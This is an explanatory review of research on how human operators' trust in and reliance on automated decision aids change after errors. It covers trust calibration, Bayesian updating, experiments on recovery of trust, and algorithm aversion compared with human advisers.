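# Trust in automated decision systems after a serious error: abandonment, uneven use and recalibration

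## Trust, reliance and calibration

A decision aid recommends, warns or classifies, but leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals use such aids to read scans, and pilots use them in flight. The people who work with an aid, its operators, must judge how much to rely on it, and a serious error can suddenly change that judgement. Some operators go back to working by hand. Others carry on as before, and two teams in one organisation may end up using the same system differently.

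Suppose a screening aid sorts medical scans into those that need a second look and those that do not. The aid is right in 90% of cases, and the radiologist who uses it would be right in 80% if she worked alone. Then the aid gets a case badly wrong, a patient is harmed, and the news reports it. At these rates the aid makes about 100 errors in every 1,000 scans, and the radiologist alone would make about 200. Errors were therefore to be expected, and the aid may well still be more accurate than she is. Whether she should now use it less depends on whether the 90% figure was right and still holds.

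### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Much of the literature uses this definition. A radiologist using an automated aid faces both conditions, because she does not know whether the aid is right about a scan, and if it is wrong, her patient suffers and she answers for it. Trust is hardly involved when a person has nothing at stake.

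Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See organised these definitions using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, which means using the system's output instead of one's own judgement. Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of switching the system on also affect what an operator intends to do, and lack of time can stop her from doing it. A researcher who infers trust directly from behaviour mistakes the effects of all these factors for trust.

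The radiologist can distrust the aid after the news story and still follow it because 200 scans are waiting or the hospital has ordered her to. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, discuss such cases as "reliance without trust". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. The reverse happens when an operator trusts the automation but has no time to engage it.

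The best summary evidence suggests that people's trust in automation is fairly loosely linked to their use of it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people, meaning that those who trusted automation more did not necessarily use it more. They also found that in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

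A small military study suggests that workload, rather than trust, can drive use. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators manage four simulated cockpit tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. The aviators could hand a task to the automation themselves or accept its help when prompted. The automation was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how long they left the automation on. Workload did predict whether they followed a prompt, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they did and 15.9 when they did not. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of trust. The trials may also have been too short for the aviators to learn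 how reliable the automation was, as they used the 70% version about as much as the 90% one. The result is still consistent with the larger review.

Some studies find a link between trust and reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between trust in an AI fact-checking aid and following its advice, which leaves over 80% of the variation in following unexplained. The paper also reports negative correlations within the separate groups it compared, so the pooled figure is weak evidence of a link.

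After an incident, an organisation can use a staff survey to find out what operators think of the aid, but only a usage log will show whether they still use it. The log will not show their reasons for using or avoiding it.

### The loop between trust and use

In Lee and See's model, trust and reliance affect each other. An operator relies on the system, sees how it performs, and trusts it more or less at the next decision. Lee and See divide what she learns into performance (the system's track record), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A news story about one error adds a single case to the track record, but it may change her view of the process more if it reveals, for example, that the developers had tested the system on a different type of patient. Trust based on only one of these three kinds of information tends to be more fragile.

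The loop between trust and reliance can also keep trust low. An operator who takes over a pump from an automatic controller no longer sees how the controller would have run it, so she gets no evidence that could restore her trust. This is less of a problem with aids that only supply information, because a person can watch the output without acting on it. The radiologist therefore keeps getting evidence about the aid if she leaves it on and overrules it, but not if she switches it off.

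Small initial differences in trust can grow. One operator trusts the system just enough to try it, sees it work and trusts it more, while a colleague with slightly less trust stays with manual control and never learns how well the system works. Lee and See suggest that this may explain why operators differ so much, though they inferred this from their model rather than from direct measurements.

Reliance also depends on self-confidence, because operators are always comparing the system with themselves. People with high confidence in their own skill and low trust in the system tend to choose manual control. The comparison is not always fair. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation copied the participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet the participants still had more confidence in themselves.

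### When trust fits the system

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capability and distrust when it falls short. A rough way to measure a radiologist's trust in an aid that reads scans is to ask what share of scans she expects it to get right. If the aid gets 90% right, her trust is well calibrated when she expects 90%, too high when she expects 99%, and too low when she expects 70%.

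A single figure can leave out a lot, so Lee and See add two refinements. The first, resolution, is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a software update lowers the aid's accuracy from 90% to 75% and the radiologist's expectation falls only from 88% to 86%, her trust has poor resolution. Her expectation was nearly right before the update, but largely by luck, because it would have been about the same whatever the aid's accuracy.

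Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. If the aid is excellent on fractures but weak on small lung nodules, a radiologist whose trust has high functional specificity trusts it on fractures and double-checks it on nodules. A public error on a nodule then lowers her trust for nodules only. If her trust has low functional specificity, she has one level of trust for the whole product, so the same error also lowers her trust on fractures. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows short-term changes in what the system can do, rather than only its long-run average.

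Researchers have to ask about trust often to observe its temporal specificity. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulated car that drove itself on the motorway, and asked them eight times per drive how much they trusted the system at that moment. In the last drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell at once and later recovered in full, which a single questionnaire at the end of the drive could easily have missed.

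*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out, in a discussion of explainable AI, that many studies measure trust with only one overall rating. That rating is not enough to assess calibration, which is the relation between trust and the system's actual performance. A trust score of five out of seven, for example, can't be judged good or bad without knowing how well the system performs.

Confidence calibration is the match between the certainty a system displays and how often it is right. For example, an aid with good confidence calibration is right on about nine in ten of the scans it marks as "90% certain". This depends only on the aid, whereas trust calibration also depends on the person using it, so either can be good when the other is poor. An aid that prints "90%" beside every scan and is right on 90% of them has perfect confidence calibration, but the radiologist may still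 distrust it, and the number doesn't help her pick out the scans to doubt. Conversely, if an aid's displayed certainty is too high, its user may have learned to discount it.

### Disuse and over-reliance

The usual names for bad reliance come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. They used "misuse" to mean over-reliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. "Over-reliance" is clearer because "misuse" suggests wrongdoing. It covers following a system when it is wrong, or relying on it more than its performance warrants. Disuse is neglecting a system or using it less than its performance warrants, and Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause. Abuse, in their terms, is when managers and designers automate a job without considering what it leaves for the operator.

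Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

Both terms compare what people do with what the system can do, so a fall in trust or use after an error is not necessarily disuse. Before the news story, the radiologist may have expected the aid to be right 99% of the time and stopped looking closely at the scans it cleared. If the story lowers her estimate to 90%, the aid's actual accuracy, her trust has fallen but become accurate. If her estimate drops to 70%, below the 80% she expects of herself, she will probably go back to reading scans alone. That is disuse, because she has given up an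 aid that is right more often than she is.

If an investigation instead found that the aid scored only 75% on images from the hospital's new scanner, going back to manual reading would be the right response for those images, even though the usage log would show the same drop as before. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring how well the aid performs on the scans it now gets.

Operators may also misjudge their own ability. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces misuse and disuse partly to people misjudging the worth of the automated option, the manual option, or both. For example, a radiologist who wrongly believes she is right 95% of the time will abandon an aid that is right 90% of the time, even if her trust in the aid is well calibrated.

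It is risky to infer well-calibrated trust from appropriate use. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as a state marked by the absence of both disuse and misuse, which holds if trust governs use. But a radiologist who thinks a useful diagnostic aid is worthless, and uses it only because the hospital requires it, may show neither disuse nor misuse even though her trust is badly calibrated.

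Researchers also disagree about whether to judge reliance case by case or overall. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and they apply both definitions to each case. By this standard, a radiologist who follows the aid on every scan over-relies on it in one case out of ten, even though she does better than she would alone. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it will produce some wrong outcomes. The case-by-case standard measures whether a person can tell good advice from bad. The overall standard is fairer to someone who has no way to tell, and it matters most when an operator is deciding whether to abandon a system.

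### Where the research came from

Research on trust in automation expanded from the 1980s, as automation spread and grew more complex, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. Many early experiments used simulated process plants, such as a pasteurisation plant whose pumps participants could run by hand or leave to a controller. Many others studied pilots and autopilots. Later, psychologists who study forecasting asked whether people will accept predictions from a formula that outperforms a human judge. They used the term algorithm aversion for people's preference for the human, especially after seeing the formula err. AI then led to much more research. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "trust in AI" and got 157 results for all years up to 2017, 1,140 for 2018 to 2020, and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023.

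Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that trust calibration assumes a known right answer and a stable standard for judging the system, and that researchers applied it to medicine, law enforcement and finance without checking whether those assumptions held. In their example, a hiker in fog follows an aid's advice about which path is shorter. When a storm breaks, she finds no shelter there, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The advice was correct about distance but did not cover these other risks. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful where the problem is well defined.

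In screening, a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether a decision aid was right, though the answer can take months and the aid may have been updated by then. When an aid advises on which of two treatments a patient would rather live with, there may be no accuracy figure to compare trust with, so it is much harder to say whether someone who stops using the aid has made a mistake.

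## How one error changes trust and use

Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, because an operator who has just watched a decision aid fail has learned something about it. To tell whether she has overreacted, we need to know how far her trust should have fallen. Statisticians often use the Beta-Bernoulli rule for this kind of problem. It treats each case as a success or a failure, and it treats what she expected beforehand as if she had learned it from a number of imagined past cases:

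expected accuracy = (S·p + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Here p is the accuracy she first expected, and S is the weight of that expectation, measured in imagined past cases. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used this rule as a benchmark for how people revise their view of an AI system.

Suppose the radiologist expects her aid to be right on 90% of scans, and her expectation has the weight of ten past cases. If the aid then fails once, her estimate should fall about eight points, to 9/11, or about 82%. If it had succeeded, her estimate would have risen less than one point, to 10/11, or about 91%. She learns little from a success because she already expected it, so the difference isn't a bias.

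How far the estimate falls depends on S. One failure lowers it to 89% for a veteran user with S = 100 and to 60% for a newcomer with S = 2. The radiologist expects to be right on 80% of scans if she works alone, so one failure gives her a reason to abandon the aid only if S is below 8.

Recovery time doesn't depend on S. A larger S makes the initial drop in her estimate smaller, but it also makes each later success raise the estimate by less, and the two effects cancel. To return to an estimate of p after one failure, she needs p/(1−p) successes in a row, which is nine if p is 0.9 and 99 if p is 0.99. Slow recovery therefore follows partly from the arithmetic, and it is slowest for people who thought the system almost perfect.

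An aid that is right 90% of the time has about a 39% chance of nine successes in a row, so another error will often come before her estimate has fully recovered. The estimate will still settle near 90% in the long run. If it had started at 99%, it would never return there for long, and it shouldn't, because 99% was too high.

### When one error should count for more

The rule assumes that the aid has a single fixed accuracy and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Both assumptions can be wrong. If an investigation traces the error to the hospital's new scanner, the radiologist should lower her estimate well below 82% for images from that scanner, but barely change it for other images. If the developer has just updated the software, the aid's earlier record may no longer apply, so S should be smaller.

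Often she will only suspect that something has changed. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a recent update broke the aid, so that it is now right only half the time, and a 95% chance that it is still right 90% of the time. After one failure, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is broken to 21%. After a second failure in a row, she should raise it to 57% and expect the aid to be right on only about 67% of scans. Two failures close together can therefore justify a response that would be excessive after one.

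An error she hears about in the news should lower her estimate of the aid's accuracy much less than one she sees herself, because journalists report an aid's errors but rarely its correct readings. The news should count for more if it reveals a cause that affects other scans.

The rule doesn't depend on how much harm an error does. An aid is no less accurate when its error injures a patient than when the same error is caught in time. But the injury may still be a good reason to use the aid differently, for example by double-checking its output wherever a mistake would do serious harm.

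### Trust in a simulated plant

In an influential 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each under manual or automatic control. After each trial, they rated their trust in the system on a ten-point scale.

The experiment had 60 trials over three days, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) adds that the pump failed for one trial on one day and for every trial on another. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply when it failed. In his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reports that the effects of both brief and continuous faults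 were spread over several trials.

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give its coefficients. With the products multiplied out, it is:

trust now = 0.570 × trust on the last trial − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault on the last trial + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance on the last trial

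Performance ranges from 0 to 100. The fault code ranges from 1, for a pump that was off by 15% on average, to 4, for one off by 35%.

If a 35% fault lasts for one trial and also cuts the plant's performance by 20 points, trust falls by 4.2 points on that trial, according to the equation. Most of that loss disappears on the next trial, when the pump works again. Trust is then still 0.9 points below its old level, and it is 0.5 and 0.3 points below on the following two trials. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling for a while and then settles at a lower level.

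This recovery is faster than the Beta-Bernoulli rule would suggest for an operator who expects high accuracy. This may be because participants could see the pump working again and judged it by its present condition rather than its long-run record.

As printed, the equation doesn't cap trust at the top of the scale, so a plant that ran perfectly would eventually earn a rating of 11.4 out of 10. It also gives a fault the same effect on a new operator as on one with years of experience. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) found that a model in which trust stabilises as a person gains experience predicted people's ratings better than this type of equation. Dekarske and colleagues point out that Lee and Moray told participants to assess the plant's performance when they rated it, which may have tied their ratings to performance more closely than usual.

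### Do people overreact?

Lee and Moray's participants encountered very few faults. Yang and colleagues studied more frequent errors. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, got a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group.

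| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Errors lowered trust roughly three times as much as correct recommendations raised it. A rational observer would show a similar pattern, although researchers often call it a negativity bias. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, a person who expects 80% accuracy should lower that estimate four times as much after a failure as she raises it after a success. For a person who expects 70%, the ratio is a little over two. The comparison is rough, because a trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy. Still, average trust after the last trial was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, in the same order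 as the aid's reliability and not far from it.

The differences among the errors are harder to defend as rational. Trust fell by 5.0 points when participants gave up a correct answer to follow the aid's wrong advice, but by only 3.7 when they kept their correct answer, although the aid was just as wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Another possible explanation is that people reject advice more often when they already doubt the aid, and are then less surprised by an error.

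People seem to forgive an error more easily when it does no damage. The effect was small (1.3 points on a 100-point scale), but a wrong answer in a picture test does little harm. The experiment can't show how much further trust would fall if an error hurt a patient.

Biswas and colleagues directly compared people's reactions with the Beta-Bernoulli rule. They had 240 US adults work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks of ten questions each, for a total of 7,200 trials. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the questions about pictures. On each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also said how likely the AI was to be right next time.

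To apply the rule, the researchers needed to estimate S, how firmly each person held her first expectation. Before each task, they asked her how accurate she would expect the AI to be after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. For example, someone who expected 90% accuracy and said she would lower that to 82% after an error had an S of about 10.

Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required. They moved an estimated 0.52 of the full step under the strictest data checks, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under the others. Where the rule called for a fall of eight points, the average reported fall was about four. On average, these people didn't overreact to single errors. But most of the benchmarks came from participants' own forecasts, so some of the gap may be because they overestimated how much a single answer would change their minds.

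Adjusting trust too little after each outcome doesn't in itself delay recovery. If a person adjusts her trust half as much as she should after both errors and successes, it falls less after an error and rises more slowly afterwards, so she still needs the same number of successes to return to her original level of trust.

### Beliefs that do not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses the same data to show that the average of half a step combines two kinds of trial. On 67.3% of trials, participants reported exactly the same belief as before. On the rest, the average step was 0.95 of what the rule required, compared with 0.49 across all trials.

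The second figure leaves out every trial on which people reported no change, so it doesn't prove that they update almost perfectly once they notice the evidence. Participants who reported no change may have learned nothing, changed their minds too little to bother moving the slider, or been tired.

Rounding could hide recoveries more than falls. With p = 0.9 and S = 10, an error should lower the estimate by eight points, but a success should raise it by less than one. A person who reports her belief only in steps of five points would show the fall at once, then give the same number through several successes even if her private estimate was rising. A staff survey after an incident could miss a recovery in the same way if it uses a coarse measure, such as a five-point scale.

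Some of the unchanged reports probably reflected a real lack of updating. Participants who never changed their report in all 30 trials started about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else and saw equally surprising answers. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points, compared with 21.1 points for the others. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their report when the AI's result was further from what they had expected. AI literacy and general trust in automation were weak predictors of whose reports would stay the same throughout a task.

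A lower opinion of the AI also made people use it less, but the effect of a single error was modest. Biswas and colleagues estimate that a ten-point fall in expected accuracy cuts the odds of a person letting the AI answer by about 15%. Someone who had let the AI answer 70% of her questions would then let it answer about 66%. Self-confidence also reduced use when the researchers held beliefs about the AI constant.

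### When trust stays down

In some experiments, trust falls and does not recover. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played a betting game about a simulated question-answering system. On each of 60 questions, they saw the system's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions were about invented facts, so participants couldn't know the answers or look them up, and the stated confidence was their main clue.

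The system was normally right 70% of the time and showed higher confidence when it was right. For one group, it gave five wrong answers in a row after the tenth question, each with a stated confidence of at least 70%, then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that never saw the faulty answers. Their judgements of the system's answers were correct 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the control group, and the group won about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2.

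The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The winnings in the table are for the period after the errors.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Winnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
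| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single confidently wrong answer lowered bets by an estimated half a cent, which could be chance. Three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, and further errors did not lower them more. After five errors, participants largely relearned to tell when the system was right, but they still bet less on it, and their bets were no higher in the last 20 questions than before.

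Some of this caution was reasonable. In normal operation, the system was always right when it showed a confidence above 55%, so the control group could rely on every high figure. But given the game's settings, a participant in the group with five errors who kept count would have seen about 14 right answers and five wrong ones at a confidence of 70% or more by the end, a success rate of about 74%. She also could not know that the fault was over. The errors came in a cluster and discredited the confidence figure she depended on, so they justified a larger loss of trust than five scattered errors would have.

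Bets are also an imperfect measure of trust. The game rewarded correct judgements and penalised wrong ones equally, so a player trying only to maximise her expected winnings would have bet the full ten cents whenever she thought she was more likely right than wrong. Even the control group bet less, which suggests that bets partly reflect dislike of losing money. The game took under seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might soften strong feelings about a system.

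Trust recovered much faster in the pasteurisation experiment than in the betting game. It's hard to say why, because the two differ in many ways. One plausible reason is that plant operators could see whether a pump was delivering the right flow, while players in the betting game could check an answer only after placing their bets and never learned why the system had failed.

### How recovery stalls

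Experience can restore a person's trust in a system only if she sees it succeed. The radiologist who needs nine successes to return to her old estimate will see them within nine scans if she consults the aid on every scan and it makes no more errors. If she consults it on one scan in ten, she will need about 90 scans. If she switches it off, her estimate stays where it was, as it does for the operator who takes over a pump.

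Mistaken distrust lasts longer than mistaken trust because a person who underestimates an automated aid may stop using it, and then she no longer sees evidence that it works better than she thought. A person who overestimates the aid keeps using it and gradually learns from its errors, provided that she notices them.

Luck can also lead two colleagues to different decisions about the same aid. Suppose two radiologists both begin with p = 0.9 and S = 10, and both expect to read 80% of scans correctly without the aid. The first sees the aid fail on her first two scans. Her estimate falls to 75%, so she goes back to reading scans by herself and never revises the estimate. The second sees 30 correct results before the same two failures, so her estimate is still 93% and she keeps using the aid. Both have followed the rule correctly, and the aid is equally good for both.

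People may also be slower to return to a system than to leave it. Raeth and Reising report an observation by Victor Riley, Parasuraman's co-author on the 1997 paper on misuse and disuse. When a pilot can do a task by hand and the automation mainly saves effort, Riley expected the pilot to switch it off quickly after a failure and back on more slowly once it worked again.

Trust may not recover even when an automated aid improves. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in a display with the help of automation whose reliability changed over time. According to a blog post by the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, one version of the aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability over 300 trials, but trust fell throughout, even after the aid had become perfect.

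The aid's accuracy alone doesn't explain this result. If reliability rose evenly, the aid was right on about 225 of the 300 trials. An observer who kept count would have lowered her estimate during the poor early trials and then raised it steadily to about 75%. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab suggests that participants decided early that the aid was not worth checking and so didn't notice it improving. They got no direct feedback on performance, so they could only find out by comparing the aid's recommendations with what they saw themselves. This explanation fits the result, but it is a theory the lab offered afterwards.

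However, people may trust a system less without using it less. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, a follow-up study, raised the possibility that people had depended on the aid more as it improved, even while they rated it less trustworthy. The researchers therefore set out to measure dependence directly, since trust ratings alone could not show whether this had happened.

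Distrust can even lead people to collect more evidence. In one of his dissertation experiments, Lee found that operators of the pasteurisation plant monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. They could watch a controller they distrusted while it was still running.

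## Whether machines are judged more harshly than people

A radiologist who trusts her screening aid less after it misreads a scan may be treating it as she would treat a colleague. Her reaction shows a bias against machines only if she would have lost less trust in a colleague who made the same mistake. The experiments described so far can't test for such a bias, because none included a human adviser for comparison.

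In the best-known comparison, *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster when both make the same mistake. They suggested that most drivers who choose a slow route dismiss the error, but that many would hesitate to use a GPS again after it made the same one.

### Betting on a model or a person

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In Study 1, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read real data about past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted the percentile at which each had performed among classmates. A statistical model also made predictions from the same data.

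The researchers first divided participants at random into four groups:

- The control group made no forecasts and saw none.
- The human group made 15 forecasts and learned after each one how the student had really done.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the real results.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw the model's forecasts and the real results as well.

Everyone then made ten more forecasts. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all ten. The bonus paid $1 for each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

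In Study 2, all 206 participants were in the model-and-human group, and the payment rule varied. In Studies 3a and 3b, 410 and 1,036 people, respectively, ranked US states online by their number of departing airline passengers, making ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast. Study 4 repeated Study 1 with 354 new participants, who chose between the model and a person from Study 1 rather than between the model and themselves.

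The model was the better choice in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters perform, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better. Yet in all four studies with a comparison group, people who had seen both were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

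Confidence ratings in Study 1 followed a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group, 2.49 in the model group and 2.63 in the model-and-human group. Participants' confidence in themselves was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 in the human group, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What the participants had seen

These participants watched a poor forecaster that was slightly better than they were, not a reliable system that failed once. In Study 1, the model would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so it came within five percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time, compared with about 14% for participants. The model's errors did no harm beyond a smaller bonus.

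Most of the fall in confidence was therefore a correction. The table compares what people expected with what the forecasters achieved. A hit is a forecast within five percentiles in Studies 1 and 4, and an exactly right rank in Study 3b. The last column shows how much closer to the truth people's expectations were, on average, if they had seen that forecaster's results.

| Study | Forecaster | Hits expected by control group | Hits expected after seeing results | Actual hits | Share of gap closed |
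|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 47% | 28% | 18% | 64% |
| 1 | Participant | 37% | 27% | 14% | 42% |
| 3b | Model | 61% | 30% | 12% | 62% |
| 3b | Participant | 33% | 17% | 4% | 57% |
| 4 | Model | 53% | 38% | 18% | 44% |
| 4 | Another person | 45% | 37% | 14% | 27% |

Even after seeing the results, people expected too much of every forecaster. In Studies 1 and 4, they corrected their expectations of the model more fully than their expectations of the person. On this measure, they were more lenient towards the person than harsh towards the model. The difference almost disappears in Study 3b, so it may depend on the task.

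The effect on choices also varied. The published test statistics imply that the correlation between seeing both forecasters perform and rejecting the model was 0.38 in Study 1 and 0.23 in Study 4, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies (3a and 3b), where the model's lead was much larger. A large, visible lead may therefore reduce the aversion, although the airline studies also differed in other ways, such as paying participants for a single forecast.

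Among people who had seen the model perform better, the effect was not statistically significant in Study 3a (p = 0.11), but it was in Study 3b, a replication with more than twice as many people (p = 0.002). The effect in the airline task is modest.

Participants also had to accept the model's forecasts completely or not at all, whereas a radiologist can usually consult an aid and overrule it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

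### Why a machine's error might count for more

One explanation is that people expect machines to be almost perfect. In three experiments reported in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) had nearly 275 students do a visual detection task with help from an automated aid or a person. The students rated automated aids more favourably than human ones, but in practice they were more likely to neglect an automated aid. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed this mismatch to a "perfect automation schema", in which people expect humans to make mistakes but machines not to, so a machine's errors count heavily against it.

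High expectations can't explain the whole effect, however. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule with S = 10, one error lowers the machine's expected accuracy from 99% to 90% and the person's from 80% to 73%. The machine's falls slightly more but stays higher. For trust in the machine to fall below trust in the person, people must see its error as a stronger sign of further errors. The radiologist may assume, for example, that a colleague misread a scan because he was tired, but that software will misread every similar scan in the same way. If she is right, the software's error is in fact stronger evidence.

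Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people choose humans because they think a human is more likely to make a perfect forecast. Every group rated the model as more likely to make one. In Study 3b, among participants who thought the model was more likely than themselves to be perfect, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Another explanation is that people lose more trust in a machine when it fails at tasks they find easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with an automated aid. Participants trusted the aid less if it missed easy targets than if it missed only difficult ones. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help.

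A human colleague who fails on easy cases will probably do worse on hard ones, so it is sensible to doubt him. This inference is less safe for AI, which can fail at tasks people find simple and still do well at tasks they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to such uneven ability. In the experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

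People who saw failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who saw failures on hard ones. That difference could be chance (p = 0.16). The similar bids are consistent with people simply counting errors, since both groups saw the same number and the new diagrams ranged from easy to hard. The study was designed to detect differences of about five cents, so it can't rule out a smaller effect.

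Easy errors did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more than hard ones (p = 0.036). They also lowered bids among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, at least when the tool had failed five times. The second result is exploratory, but it may explain why the older experiments found a stronger effect. People who already know that AI is good at some hard tasks and bad at some easy ones may find an easy error less alarming.

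*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* reports an experiment in which about 650 people saw a system make a wrong financial forecast. Their average trust rating afterwards was 63.2 if the task was easier and 66.6 if it was harder. The difference is in the direction Madhavan and colleagues would predict, but it is small.

People may also judge a machine's errors more harshly because they think it can't learn from them. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster on a scale where 3 meant no difference and 5 meant the human was much better. Average ratings were 3.7 to 3.9 for learning from mistakes and 3.6 to 3.9 for getting better with practice. Participants rated the model better at weighing information consistently.

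Someone who believes that a person will improve after a mistake and a machine will repeat it has reason to give the machine's mistake more weight when predicting future performance. That belief was reasonable for the fixed statistical model in these studies, but it may be wrong for a screening aid whose developer retrains it after an incident. Dietvorst and colleagues collected these ratings only to explore possible causes, so the ratings don't show that the belief drove people's choices.

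Later evidence gives the explanation some support. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reviews studies in which showing people that an algorithm can learn reduced their aversion to it. In the experiment on financial forecasts, participants saw a system labelled "algorithm" as more mechanical and repetitive than one labelled "AI". After the error, they rated their trust in the "algorithm" at 62.7 and in the "AI" at 67.1.

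### Trust before the error and forgiveness after it

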